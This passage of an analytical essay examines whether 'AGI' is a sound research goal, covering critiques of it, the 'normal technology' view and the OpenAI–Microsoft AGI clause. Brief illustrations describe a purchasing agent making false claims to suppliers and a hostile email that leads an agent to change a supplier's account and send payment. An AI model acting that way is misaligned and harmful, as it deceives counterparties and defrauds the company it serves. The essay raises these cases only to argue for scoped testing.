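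- Generality debt: people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions they will have to make anyway.
- Normalized exclusion: the people a system affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in what developers build.

The paper cites Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example of the value-neutrality trap. Leike and Hutter later showed that its scores depend on the choice of programming language, which supports the paper's point because someone has to make that choice. Chollet designed his ARC tests partly to get researchers to try new approaches, but the paper argues that in practice they became one more benchmark on which companies compete for the top score.

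Generality debt matters most for safety. The name comes from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. When the paper company bought its fixed ordering rule, somebody had to decide how much stock to hold and how many boxes the system could order. With the general agent, the company can skip such decisions because the agent will find some way to handle whatever comes up. The company still needs to decide whether the agent may make false claims when bargaining or sign a two-year contract, but it might not do so until a supplier complains, when the agent has already made that decision many times.

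Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find at least eight meanings of "generality" in AI research, including performing a wide variety of tasks, succeeding on unseen data, and producing results that surprise people. A developer who promises more generality without choosing a meaning hasn't told anyone what to test. Their paper also cites Saxon and colleagues on "holistic" benchmarks, which are often collections of separate small tasks. Each task may measure something real, but the collection may not match what users need.

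### Can anyone test a system without a defined scope?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres take the point about testing further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they hold responsible for much of the drive to build AGI. In the abstract, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but can't appropriately test an undefined system for safety. Engineers normally check that a product works under standard operating conditions, and, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the argument, those conditions are hard to identify for something advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".

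Gebru and Torres also trace the ideals behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they think the movement to build AGI still contains many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. This history could explain why some harms get less attention than others. But an engineering goal can have bad origins and still be a good goal, so the historical argument can't replace the argument about testing.

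The argument about testing is strong against the claim that AGI as such is safe, because that claim has no limits and no set of tests could support it. The argument is weaker against testing a particular system. A company that releases a general agent also chooses its tools, its permissions and the computers it can reach, and engineers can test the agent within those limits. They can also test for a specific danger, such as the ability to break into other companies' networks, without listing everything the agent might do. These tests cover only part of what a general agent can do, but they don't depend on whether the agent counts as AGI.

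### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose doing much of the work of AI safety where people use models, rather than in the models themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Electricity and the internet also count as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI will have little effect. The essay describes AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control, and rejects treating it as something like a separate species.

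In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to take decades. On catastrophic risks, he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track." He recommends that governments support the spread of AI and improve resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

A forged invoice shows why it matters where a model's output is used. When someone asks a model for a polite letter about a change of bank account, nothing in the request shows whether the letter is honest. The paper company's accounts department can phone the supplier before paying, and that check works whether a person or any model wrote the letter. A developer who made one model refuse all such requests would inconvenience honest suppliers, and the fraudster could still use another model.

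In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they should have made clearer that resilience helps against more diffuse risks as well as potential catastrophes. Because they see AI's impacts as hard to foresee, they think institutions have to react quickly rather than rely on predictions or try to prevent all harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* responds to a critic who thinks that AI's emergent capabilities justify restrictions on what companies can release. It sets out the disadvantages of such restrictions, discusses ways to build resilience without them, and examines why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a serious difficulty for the whole approach, which depends on defences being funded.

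*AI is not normal technology* disputes the reasoning in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually, at least at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection is logically right. The speed at which offices adopt AI affects how long society has to prepare, but it doesn't show what the systems will be able to do by then. The reply accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, a country can't risk slowing its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

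The attack on Hugging Face challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's essay more than any argument about speed does. The harm came from a developer's own test, so it didn't depend on slow-moving customers adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that this was an institutional failure that better isolation, monitoring and outside inspection might have prevented. But those safeguards would have to operate inside the developer, starting long before deployment.

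### Reasons to keep AGI in view

The simplest reason to discuss AGI is that companies say they are building it. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki name three main goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They also concede that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". These plans are hard to assess without discussing AGI. McLean and colleagues add that work on standards and regulation has to begin before the first AGI exists, partly because a system that redesigns itself could make the initial controls useless.

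This is a reason to study AGI, but not necessarily to pursue it. Most of the six traps concern AGI as the goal of a research field, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept all the risk research that McLean and colleagues want if the researchers say which system they mean.

Another reason is that some harms appear only when abilities are combined. Suppose one program reads suppliers' emails, a second writes code and a third makes payments. A hostile email can mislead the first program, but that program can't pay anyone. An agent that does all three could read the email, write a script that changes the supplier's account number, and send the money. Tests of the separate programs wouldn't reveal this, and a list of past harms would include it only after it had happened. Thinking about a very general agent encourages people to look for such combinations in advance. But a description of the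 specific combination, such as "an agent that reads outside email and can make payments", is much more useful to a tester than the term "AGI".

Supporters can also say that a shared target makes progress measurable. GPT-5, for example, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI measure by Hendrycks and colleagues. For assessing harm, the scores for separate abilities are more informative than the total. A rise in the memory score from zero, unlike an equal rise in the general knowledge score, would suggest that an agent can carry a harmful lesson from one job to the next.

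Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether better definitions could remove the traps. They credit the grid by Morris and colleagues at DeepMind with separating some of the disagreements, and they can't rule out further improvements. But they expect the term "AGI" to keep encouraging hype however carefully researchers define it, and they think its main attraction, a single vision for the whole field, conflicts with their preference for many specific goals. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

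Their fallback is vaguer than any definition of AGI they criticise, and every AI company already claims to pursue it. The recommendation to set many specific goals is much better. A developer following it would say, for instance, that its purchasing agent should cut costs by 5% without making false statements to suppliers, which a tester can check and a supplier can dispute.

### A definition with a price

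OpenAI has attached promises and money to the term "AGI". Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also pledges that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

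Because the definition required high autonomy, the pledge would not have applied to a rival close to building an excellent adviser that never acts, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. The charter also did not specify who would judge whether a rival was close enough or safe enough.

A contract that depends on AGI needs a firm definition of it. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

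This definition is almost unrelated to the charter's. A chatbot with no autonomy could satisfy it by selling well enough, while a highly autonomous system that could do most jobs might fail it if competitors drove the price of such work close to zero. A regulator could not judge from either result how dangerous the system was. The clause also gave each company a financial interest in whether a system counted as AGI, since OpenAI stood to gain if it did and Microsoft stood to lose.

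OpenAI and Microsoft reduced the stakes of declaring AGI in two steps. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but the panel's verdict could still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods. The terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others.

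On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applies, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. On that reading, no revenue-share payment depended on whether AGI had been reached by September, when OpenAI's president said he thought it was already here. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel.

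### Did OpenAI change course when it changed its language?

The day before the new agreement, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It is much longer than the charter but uses the term "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, and is mostly about democratisation, empowerment, prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that the company is now less concerned with AGI and more interested in distributing its technology widely. She also quotes Altman's explanation, from his personal blog, that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds a shift from the long-term risks of AGI towards problems that already draw criticism, such as concentrated power and the distribution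 of economic gains.

The new document covers more kinds of harm, including catastrophic harm, "local harms" and corrosive effects on society. It also calls for defences against new pathogens and cyberattacks, and these defences wouldn't depend on any one laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise much of this as resilience. But the document drops the pledge to stop competing. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would start such a period or who would decide it had begun.

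There is little sign that the change of language altered what OpenAI was building. The principles keep the old mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and aim to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. OpenAI's *Public policy* page gives the same mission. Six weeks after the principles appeared, Altman and Pachocki announced the plan for a personal AGI and predicted that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. But they rejected a future in which AI automates everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and wrote that people should keep setting the direction. The charter's definition lacked this limit on autonomy, though the limit still allows a very general agent that works on its own for long periods.

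Public documents can't show every research decision, and a few months is little time to redirect a large company. Still, OpenAI's products suggest the same direction. According to heise online, OpenAI was already presenting GPT-5.5 as an agent-like model for software development, research and data analysis when the principles came out. By September, it had released the more capable Astra.

This is a mixed result for the critics, who wanted researchers to replace AGI with specific goals. OpenAI used the word less but kept the general aim. It also gave up a commitment that was vague but had a stated trigger. OpenAI made more precise commitments that autumn, after the attack on Hugging Face, when it proposed safety documentation for each frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer can apply that rule without deciding whether the model in training is an AGI.
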